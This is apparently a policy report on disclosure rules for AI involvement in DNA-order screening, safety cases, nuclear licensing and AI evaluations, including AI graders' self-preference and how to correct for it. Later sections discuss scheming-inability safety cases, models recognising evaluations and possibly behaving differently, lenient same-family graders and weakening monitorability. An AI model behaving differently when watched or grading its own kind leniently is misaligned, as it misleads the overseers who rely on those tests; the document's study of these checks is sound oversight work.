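Someone planning harm will describe a DNA order as harmless, and no declaration will stop them. A rule that gave declared projects lighter screening would therefore be worse than no rule. Suppliers should screen every order as though the customer had declared nothing, and a reassuring answer should never be enough to clear a flag.

The declaration is still useful because nearly all customers are honest. Their answers help reviewers resolve ambiguous matches quickly, which leaves more time for orders that make no sense. The declaration also requires a dishonest customer to invent a function that fits the sequence and an approval number that a committee will confirm. If authorities later investigate, they will find the false answer in records that the supplier must keep for eight years. Approval numbers could also help them connect orders that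 one customer split among several suppliers.

These advantages are smaller where no committee exists. A privately funded company or an individual may have no approval number to give, and the November policy doesn't cover them. Suppliers could ask these customers for other evidence, but until Congress acts, the customers can order from a supplier that doesn't ask.

### When nearly every design involves AI

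A yes-or-no question about AI use would soon become useless, as it already has for writing help. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 orders a month and half of them contain AI-designed sequences. Spending 20 minutes on each of those would take staff about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly ten full-time reviewers, and nearly all that time would go to harmless enzymes and antibodies. Reading the declarations only for the 2% of orders that screening software flagged would take about 67 hours.

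Reading only those could miss the vaccine team's redesigned protein, because the software might not flag it. The supplier can cover this case automatically by running both the order and the declared starting protein through the software. A person then needs to look only if either one matches.

The most useful questions on the order form are what the sequence is meant to do and what it was derived from. A supplier can act on the answers whether a chemist, an older computer program or an AI system designed the sequence, so these questions will stay useful even if AI design becomes common. Once almost every customer answers yes to the question about software, suppliers can drop it and keep the other two. The biosafety committee should keep asking for the model and its version so that it can trace the affected projects if the model turns out to be faulty.

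## Disclosure rules for safety cases written with AI

When a biosafety committee learns that an AI system wrote a risk assessment, it still has to work out which parts to distrust. A safety case makes this easier because it breaks the reasoning into separate claims, and a disclosure can give the source of each one. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs already have to write safety cases, and AI developers have begun to do so too.

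### A safety case for the air tank

Suppose the plant replaces its compressed-air tank with an identical new one. The engineer has to convince the inspectorate that the tank can run for six months before anyone examines the weld.

The main claim is that the tank is safe at 2 megapascals for six months. The argument divides this into two smaller claims, that the wall can carry the stress and that the weld at the pipe joint will not crack. The evidence for the first is the engineer's hand calculation, which gives a stress of 100 megapascals against a permitted 140. The evidence for the second is a computer model in which the weld withstands 1,000 pressure cycles, together with gauge readings from the old tank, which went through four cycles a day, or about 730 in six months.

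A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Here, every calculation assumes that the pressure stays at 2 megapascals. If the switch that stops the compressor fails and the pressure reaches 3 megapascals, the stress in the wall rises to 150 megapascals, which is over the limit. The engineer can answer this defeater by testing the relief valve, which should let air out well before the pressure gets that high. Until someone tests the valve, the safety case is incomplete, even though every number in it is correct.

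### What changes when an AI system writes it

An AI system can write any of these parts. It might word the main claim too broadly ("the tank is safe"), so readers think it covers years of use. It might cite a real test report about a different weld as evidence. The worst mistake is leaving a hazard out of the argument, because the text reads just as well without it.

A long, careful document used to be some evidence of effort. An engineer who wrote forty pages on how a tank could fail would probably think of the relief valve. An AI system can write those pages in minutes, and its user may not have thought about anything in them.

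A long list of defeaters can also make a safety case look more careful than it is. *ARGOS* (2026) tested AI-written hazard scenarios for robots, including one that delivers hot water. One prompting method produced six variations on the risk of slipping. Human reviewers with experience of safety-critical systems marked down such "Correct Nonsense", but an AI judge did not. A better method produced a scenario in which a safety stop could itself cause a hazard with the water. AI judges also rated scenarios about 1.5 points higher than people did, on a scale where typical scores were between 6 and 9.

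Letting one model both write and review a safety case is risky. A model that overlooked a relief valve while drafting may well overlook it again while reviewing, and its favourable review would look like an independent opinion.

### A safety case that people wrote without thinking

People can also produce a safety case without examining the hazards. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, explained in a 2013 speech, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, that leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe.

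*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, which the manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The review called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230. According to the explanation reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork.

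The review also found that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified", but had given its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ endorsed the work without reading BAE's reports.

A disclosure rule for safety cases should require a statement of which hazards nobody has finished assessing and what the independent adviser has read, whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Readers of the Nimrod safety case needed that information. A statement that nobody had used AI would have been true, but it would have reassured them for no good reason.

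### Tests of AI-written arguments

NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) looked for evidence that language models can produce or assess assurance cases, which are safety cases and similar arguments about other properties, such as security. Their paper, *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, found 14 works on the subject, eight of which tested how well the models performed. Some tests only asked the model about notation, which it could have learned from online manuals. Others checked whether it could reproduce what people had written. In one, a model looked for defeaters to 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider and fully matched more than half of the defeaters people had written.

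However, the examples were published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had read. Most were also small academic exercises. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown that the method works for a full safety argument. They suggested comparing it with the cheaper alternative of giving engineers a checklist of common defeaters.

It is hard even to agree on whether an AI-written defeater is good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed 171 of them, written for a car's cruise control and for the collider's protection system. Two experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it identified a flaw, located it and explained why it mattered. One defeater was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single system to detect escaping particles. It scored 2 for identifying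 the flaw and 2 for locating the exact claim, but 1 for its explanation, which was vague. Another was that nobody understood the inside of the car's radar system. It scored 0 for location because it did not identify any claim.

The experts gave the same "why" score to 42 of 75 cruise-control defeaters, or 56%. Given how often each expert used each score, they would have agreed on 57% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was −0.02 for the "why" score and ranged from 0.15 to 0.44 for the other scores.

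Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program that predicted the experts' scores fairly well. But it learned from defeaters the two experts had agreed on, and the scores mostly reflect how specific and reasonable a defeater sounds, so they don't establish whether the collider has the flaw.

AI reviewers also disagree with each other. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) had four models review four human-written assurance cases on four criteria, producing 960 reviews. The models' agreement on individual ratings was close to chance, and often slightly below it, even though their average ratings looked similar, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (perfect) to 5 (hopeless). Step-by-step instructions made the reviews much more informative, but experts still had to refine some of them.

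These tests used models from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better. Even with better models, it would still be unclear what a good defeater is and whether people supervise AI drafts carefully. Graydon and Lehman call for experiments on how well people do this. They argue that "the thinking is the hard part" of a safety case and that automation makes short cuts more tempting.

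### Nuclear licensing

The use of AI to write safety documents has advanced furthest in nuclear licensing, where the pressure to save time is intense. A May 2025 executive order gives the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026), a presentation by an Argonne National Laboratory researcher, contrasts that limit with the roughly seven years and $500 million that the reactor company NuScale needed.

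In the United States, the applicant's safety analysis report serves much the same purpose as a British safety case. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) describes a trial in which a tool from the company Everstar turned existing safety documents for a generic gas-cooled reactor into a 208-page licence chapter. The tool took about a day, compared with four to six weeks for a team of people. The Department of Energy (DOE), which ran the trial with Microsoft and two national laboratories, said an expert had found the result consistent with a first draft. The tool has to cite its sources, and the department says the tool can detect gaps and contradictions that people might miss even after several rounds of review.

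The tool also had trouble telling safety limits from operating ranges. Suppose a coolant normally runs at 500 to 550°C and must never exceed 700°C. A draft that gave 700°C as the top of the normal range would let operators run the reactor with no margin. Because the number comes from a real document, a reader checking that each figure had a source could easily miss the mistake.

The department plans to have AI write drafts and experts refine them, and it wants a formal NRC working group on the subject. The NRC also uses AI, and *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026) reports that the technology has shortened its reviews. The same model could therefore help write an application and then review it. To avoid that, the regulator would need to know which model the applicant used.

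The NRC's public page on AI, *Super Intelligence* (2026), describes the agency's own plans and sets no disclosure rule for applicants. In October 2026 the NRC finalized a rule that lets applicants reuse analyses from government demonstration reactors. According to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), applicants remain responsible for meeting every requirement and must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. The rule isn't about AI, but an AI tool can easily omit those differences when it converts one reactor's documents into another's application.

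### The duty to be complete and accurate

The NRC's *Part 50 section 2 final supporting statement 2* acknowledges that the agency bases its decisions largely on what applicants tell it. 10 CFR 50.9 therefore requires that information from applicants and licence holders be "complete and accurate in all material respects". If they discover something with significant implications for public health and safety, they must notify the agency within two working days.

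This is stricter than patent law, because the NRC doesn't have to prove an intent to deceive. In 1978 a federal appeals court upheld the NRC's finding that the utility Virginia Electric and Power had made false statements about a geological fault at its North Anna site. The court agreed that an omission could count as a false statement, even if the company had not known it was misleading anyone.

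Deliberate deception can bring larger penalties. In 2001 the operator of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio persuaded the NRC to let it postpone an inspection. Workers later found that acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. In 2006 the company agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the agency.

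An applicant is just as responsible for a wrong coolant limit if an AI system wrote it. But if a chapter turns out to be correct, 50.9 does not clearly require the applicant to disclose that AI drafted it, or that nobody at the company could explain it. The NRC could close much of this gap without a new rule. Its staff already send applicants formal requests for more information, and could use these to ask what AI wrote and who checked it. The answers would also have to be complete and accurate.

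### The case for a ban

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants the government to go further and ban the use of AI in the nuclear-energy permitting process. Its report *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that writing licence documents is a way to ensure that the people responsible for a reactor understand and control its risks. AI can produce the documents without giving those people that understanding. The report adds that people tend to trust automated output, so finding subtle errors in a convincing AI-drafted chapter could take longer than writing it unaided.

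The report supports its argument with badly outdated evidence, namely error rates from old models and a study in which experienced programmers worked 19% slower with early-2025 tools. The point about understanding is stronger, because it would apply even to a draft without errors. After an accident, operators need to know why a limit was set where it was. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Lord Cullen, a judge who led a British rail inquiry, who likewise described safety cases as "an aid to thinking about risk".

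A ban would be hard to enforce, since nobody can reliably tell whether an engineer consulted a chatbot, and it would rule out using AI to search documents for contradictions. It also wouldn't have helped with Nimrod. It would be better for the regulator to test understanding directly by questioning the people who signed each chapter, without letting them use the AI tool.

fissionstack, in *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?*, proposes a middle course. The nuclear industry keeps strict accounts of its nuclear material, and the blog argues that it should account for AI contributions to licence documents as well.

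### AI developers' own safety cases

AI developers have a further conflict of interest, because they could use a model to help write the argument that the same model is safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, introduced safety cases and a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. These provisions establish who is responsible for a decision, but they don't show outsiders which claims an AI system wrote or checked. Developers have no common format for disclosing this.

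A safety case from Google DeepMind shows how much outsiders can find when a company publishes its argument step by step. The company claims that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argues that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans. Tests indicated that Gemini did not have both.

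*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) accepts much of the testing but challenges the premise that severe harm requires stealth. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing such harm. The reviewers pointed to two failures that involved no stealth. In July 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release.

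The CrowdStrike example is a good defeater. Knight Capital's loss is a weaker one because it falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The reviewers had to choose a threshold themselves because DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm". They also had no hazard analysis, and nothing stating whether the claim covered only the model or also the tools attached to it.

The reviewers recommend that developers supply this kind of information, along with the purpose of the case and how long it remains valid. Developers should also state who or what produced each claim. If the model under assessment had written the premise about stealth, reviewers would have a strong reason to examine that premise first.

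### Disclosure attached to each claim

A single statement that "AI assisted with this safety case" would not direct reviewers to the premise about stealth or to the relief valve. Each claim should carry its own short record of who or what produced it, who checked it and how, and whether the checker was independent. For the air tank, the record might look like this:

| Claim | Produced by | Checked by, and how | Independent check? |
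|---|---|---|---|
| The wall can carry the stress | Engineer, by hand | A second engineer, from another firm, recalculated it | Yes |
| The weld withstands 1,000 cycles | AI agent (exact version), using a computer model | Engineer read the summary but did not rerun the model | No |
| The tank will go through about 730 cycles | AI agent, from the old tank's gauge readings | Engineer counted two days by hand but did not check the gauge | No |
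| The case covers every serious way the tank could fail | AI agent | The same model reviewed the list | No |

The inspector can pass quickly over the first row and ask for the weld model to be rerun. The last row is the most useful. Nobody can attach a disclosure to a hazard missing from the case, so the rule has to require a separate claim that the list of hazards is complete. When the inspector sees that only an AI system has considered that claim, the sensible response is to make a new list, which would very likely include a stuck relief valve.

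An independent checker should have had no part in producing the claim, should work from the original evidence, and should not depend for pay or promotion on the people seeking approval. The Boeing employees who reviewed the 737 MAX for the regulator would have failed the last condition. A second AI model may be a useful extra check, but it should not count as independent, since different models can miss the same errors, and a person has to examine what it found.

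The form must accept "not checked" as an answer. If that answer leads to automatic rejection, people will write that they checked everything. For the same reason, a regulator should respond to an unchecked claim by asking for a check, and penalize only false entries.

If the Nimrod safety case had included this record, the authorship column would have been useless because it would have listed people throughout. In the checking column, QinetiQ would have had to state what it had read. It could have admitted that it had read none of the reports or signed a specific lie, and signing a specific lie is harder than endorsing a thick document in general terms.

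### What it would cost

The collider's assurance case has 506 elements. At five minutes each, recording who produced and checked them would take about 42 hours, or one working week. If one element in ten also needs an independent check that takes a day, the checks would add about ten weeks of one person's time. The external review of DeepMind's much shorter case took six people about four person-months in total.

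For comparison, the DOE trial saved a team four to six weeks on one chapter. If the team had four people, it saved 16 to 24 weeks of work, and ten weeks of checking would use up about half of that. These figures are rough, and a licence chapter differs from a particle accelerator, but they suggest that an applicant could do serious checks and still finish sooner than without AI.

Even this would burden a small firm with one air tank. Such a firm should need an independent check only for claims that could lead to a death if they were false and that no other safeguard covers. For the tank, those are the claims that the weld is strong enough and that the hazard list is complete.

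The greater danger is that people fill in the record as a formality, copying "checked by engineer" into every row. A regulator can discourage this with an afternoon's spot check, picking three rows at random and asking the named checkers to explain, without notes, what they did and what would have made them reject the claim.

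## Disclosure rules for AI systems used to evaluate other AI systems

An AI developer's safety case relies heavily on evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. AI systems now help with every step of those tests, and the model that grades the answers often comes from the same company as the model being tested. Someone who reads that a model gave unsafe answers to 4% of prompts needs to know who or what decided which answers were unsafe.

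### Where errors enter an evaluation

An evaluation starts with test items, such as questions, tasks or simulated situations. An AI system can write thousands of them in an afternoon, but some will be ambiguous or have the wrong reference answer, and the system may leave out situations it handles badly. Tests are also less informative if the developer trained the model on similar ones. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on its new model, illustrates this problem. Six days after publication, the company amended the card to clarify, among other things, which alignment tests it had built after training.

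An AI system often plays the user during a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with two levels of safeguards) describes a simulated influence campaign in which Claude played the people being influenced. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because a model that persuades simulated people may not persuade real ones.

Technical settings can also change what a test measures. Fable 5.1 passes some requests to an older model when a safety filter flags them. In one test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages, the older model handled 95% of the requests that got a valid response. The published attack success rate of 9.3% therefore mostly reflects the older model. No attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

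The analysis also involves choices, such as how to count refusals. In tests of dangerous knowledge, OpenAI uses automated probes to find refusals and counts them as successes, which gives a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a blog post that quotes this method, suggests that the method produced the few large gains in the results. A reader unaware of this adjustment could mistake more frequent refusals for greater knowledge.

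Finally, the report can describe the test wrongly. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected an earlier system card that had described a grading change the company had not yet made when it produced the published scores. Anthropic does not attribute the mistake to AI, but an AI system that drafts a report from planning documents could easily make the same mistake.

### How AI graders go wrong

A grader can pass an answer that should fail (a false pass) or fail one that should pass (a false fail). In safety tests, false passes are usually more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is.

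Researchers have paid most attention to self-preference, the tendency of a model to favour its own answers. This is hard to measure, since a model may give its own answers high marks simply because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the marks a model gives itself with independent judgements of the same answers.

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models grade their own and each other's work on tests where a program can check the result, such as whether a piece of code works. For each grader, they divided the rate at which it passed its own failed answers by the rate at which it passed failed answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

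On coding tasks, the ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate grader on those tasks, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high overall accuracy does not show that a model can grade itself. On an instruction-following test, the effect was weaker and statistically significant for only two models. A panel of five graders from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

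Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with partly subjective grading criteria. GPT-5's ratio there was about 1.5, while Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than those of other models. Self-preference shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points, enough to change which model ranked first. No program can check these answers, so the researchers used a panel of AI graders as their reference.

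Changing the grader to another model from the same developer may not prevent biased scores. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude graders tended to give higher scores to other models in their own families. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also found a preference for models in the grader's own family, even though no grader in the study marked its own answers.

Two studies differ on whether hiding models' names from AI graders reduces their bias toward their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every grader ranked its own answer more favourably than outside graders did, and concealing the names made little difference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models graded sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared pool, so writing style could not reveal which model had chosen a set. Self-preference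 disappeared when the grading was blind. Labelling a set as the grader's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

Both results make sense if graders respond to familiar style as well as to labels. Evaluators should therefore hide the names, which takes almost no effort, but still measure how often the grader is wrong about the model they are testing.

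### How a grader can change a decision

Suppose a company will release a model only if it gives unsafe answers to at most 8% of 1,000 difficult prompts. The model gives 100 unsafe answers, or 10%, so the company should not release it.

An unrelated grader wrongly passes 20 of the 100 unsafe answers and wrongly fails 9 of the 900 safe ones. It fails 89 of the 1,000 answers in total, so the reported failure rate is 8.9%, and the company delays the release.

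A grader from the model's own family is just as accurate on safe answers but wrongly passes 30% of the unsafe ones, 1.5 times as many as before. It catches 70 unsafe answers and flags 9 safe ones, so the reported rate is now 7.9%, and the company releases the model.

A reader who knows the grader's error rates can correct for them. If *r* is the reported failure rate, *a* the false-pass rate and *b* the false-fail rate, the true failure rate is (*r* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*). For the second grader this is (0.079 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.3 − 0.01), or 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction and a confidence interval that allows for chance in both the test and the measurement of the grader's errors.

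That interval can be wide. If the company estimated the 30% from only 50 unsafe answers, of which the grader passed 15, the true failure rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 13%. The company should then report 10% with that range, and it could not be sure that the model met its limit.

The correction also fails if the company measures the grader's errors on the wrong model. Suppose it finds a false-pass rate of 20% on answers from another developer's model and applies it to its own. The corrected result is 8.7%, which is closer to the truth than 7.9% but still too low. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns of this problem when one set of error rates is used to compare several models. It proposes reporting *J* = 1 − *a* − *b* and how much *J* differs between the models. When *J* is small, the grader is little better than guessing, and dividing by *J* magnifies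 any mistake in the error rates.

### What system cards and evaluators disclose

Anthropic's September 2026 card names the AI systems that did much of the evaluation. For its main audit of the new model's behaviour, the company ran about 4,100 sessions based on about 2,100 scenarios, most written by hand. The earlier model Mythos 5 and a version of it without the usual safety training played the users and probed for bad behaviour. Mythos 5 then scored the results on several dozen measures.

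Readers can learn from these details that a close relative of the tested model graded it. But the description of the audit gives no false-pass rate for Mythos 5. The scores have confidence intervals, which show how much they might vary by chance but not whether the grader is consistently too lenient.

Anthropic tested for one kind of leniency by asking Claude models to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, sometimes saying that Claude had produced them and sometimes naming another developer's model. Mythos 5.1 was 0.1 points more lenient, on a ten-point scale, when told that the author was Claude. It was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, so Mythos 5, which graded the audit, had apparently passed this test. Because only the label changed, the test could not detect a preference for Claude's style of writing or reasoning.

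Mythos 5 also reviewed a near-final draft of the alignment assessment, with access to many of Anthropic's internal messages. Anthropic published the instructions it gave the model and the review, which called the draft accurate but listed some omissions. For example, staff had grouped a reported security incident with two other observations, which the card did not describe individually. Anthropic replied that it needed outside partners' permission to describe them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a similar review by Claude.

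Such a review is useful because an AI system can compare a draft with far more internal messages than a person has time to read. However, it is not independent, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose its instructions and decided what it could read. A second model's check of a safety case is not independent for the same reason.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a better method to check its AI monitor in a study of cheating by AI agents. People identified examples of cheating by hand, and AISI used these to estimate how many cases the monitor missed.

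Evaluators should also report how often the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested, because it may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a figure of 43% from Anthropic's card for that model. The two figures measure different things, because Anthropic counted only transcripts in which a judge model connected internal signs of awareness to a choice the tested model made.

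cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is a fair criticism, since neither percentage tells a reader whether the published scores are too favourable, or by how much. An evaluation disclosure should give the rate, explain how the evaluator measured it, and state any known effect on the results. The figure also needs to be recent. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

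### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that they must also disclose any involvement by third-party evaluators, and that a system card containing this information is enough. A developer therefore must disclose that an outside firm helped with the assessment, but not that its own model graded the answers.

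The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. DLA Piper (2025) notes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A California Assembly analysis shows that, while the bill was under discussion, lawmakers added this exception and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million. The maximum is now $1 million per violation.

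If the 7.9% in the example concerned a catastrophic risk, the company could say that it honestly believed the figure. It is less clear that publishing the figure without measuring the grader's errors was reasonable, because researchers had published so much evidence of self-preference by late 2026. No court has decided such a case. A rule requiring companies to disclose the grader's error rate would make the question much simpler.

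SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation. This would cover a staff member who knew that the company had chosen a lenient grader, but not an outside evaluator who noticed the same thing. The law does not require audits, though Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have.

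New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The act also prohibits false statements in the required documents, and New York's general labour law protects employees who report lawbreaking.

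Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Published summaries of the New York and Illinois laws mention no duty to disclose AI's role in an evaluation.

The EU has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, separate from its code on marking AI-generated content. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the general-purpose code agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Signatories must also normally involve independent outside evaluators, and they promise not to retaliate against workers who give the office information about systemic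 risks.

The code doesn't specifically require companies to identify AI graders, although a full description of the method would have to include them. Five samples would help an official understand a test but would be too few to establish a false-pass rate. The AI Act itself binds companies whether or not they sign the code. It allows fines for violations such as giving the AI Office misleading information in response to a request, with the same maximum as for breaking the Act's marking rules.

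### What an evaluation disclosure should contain

The table lists the minimum disclosures for evaluations that inform a decision to release or restrict a model. Most entries need only a sentence or two, but the entry on the grader's errors requires substantial work.

| Subject | What to disclose | How to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | Who or what wrote them, how many a person checked, and whether the developer trained on similar ones | Inspect a random sample and the training records |
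| Tested system | Exact version, settings and safeguards, and the share of answers that came from another model | Compare with the session logs |
| Simulated users and tools | Which model played them | Compare with the session logs |
| Grader | Exact version, instructions, relationship to the tested model, and false-pass and false-fail rates on that model's answers | Have people regrade a random sample |
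| Analysis | Runs left out, treatment of refusals, and any choices an AI system made | Recalculate the result from the raw scores |
| Awareness of testing | How often it appeared, how the evaluator measured it, and any known effect on behaviour | Review a sample of transcripts |
| The model's part in its own assessment | Anything the tested model or a relative wrote, graded or reviewed | Check logs and drafts |
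| Responsibility | The person who answers for the result, and what nobody checked | Question that person |

The disclosure should draw on the original logs, because agents' accounts of their own work can be wrong. If the tested model had no part in its own assessment, the developer should state that too.

An independent evaluator should verify the disclosure, and the developer should not be able to choose which transcripts that evaluator sees. The check on the grader must include answers it passed, because the false passes are among them. In the example, the second grader passed 921 answers, 30 of them unsafe. An auditor who regraded 200 of these at random would expect to find six or seven unsafe ones. If the company had claimed a false-pass rate of 5%, the auditor would expect only about one, so the audit would very probably show that the claim was false.

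The auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could do this work, and the AI Office could ask for it in Europe. Auditors must also disclose their own use of AI. An auditor who used the developer's model to regrade the answers would probably repeat the model's mistakes and report close agreement with the original grades.

### Leaked tests, trade secrets and small evaluators

Evaluators can name the grader and give its error rates without revealing any test questions. They have good reason to keep the questions private, since a model that has trained on them may do well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Developers can give the full set of questions to an auditor in confidence and publish a few that they no longer use.

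Running an evaluation can also leak its tests. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that some outside evaluators withheld their private prompts from Fable 5 because Anthropic would keep prompts and answers for 30 days. An AI grader creates the same risk because its provider receives both the question and the answer. Evaluators with sensitive tests should run the grader on their own computers or get a written promise that the provider won't keep the data.

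Commercial secrecy is a weaker objection, at least for the basic facts. Anthropic already publicly names the models that conduct and grade its audit, with no obvious harm to its business. A company that uses an unreleased model as a grader could give the public a code name and the error rates, and give the regulator the rest. If a contract prevents the company from describing an incident, it should say that it has left something out and name who can permit publication.

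The burden on small evaluators is a more serious concern. At five minutes an answer, regrading 200 answers takes about 17 hours, and a university group may run dozens of tests. Using another group's error rates would save time, but they may not apply to a different model or set of questions. A group that publishes a benchmark for general interest should only have to name the grader and state that it has not measured the grader's errors. If a developer later uses the result to justify releasing a model, the developer should pay for measuring them.

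Human graders make mistakes too, and experts sometimes agree only about as often as chance would predict, as they did over why some AI-written defeaters mattered. Evaluators should therefore have two people separately regrade part of the sample and report how often they agree. If the two often disagree, the test needs clearer grading criteria before anyone can calculate a useful error rate for the AI.
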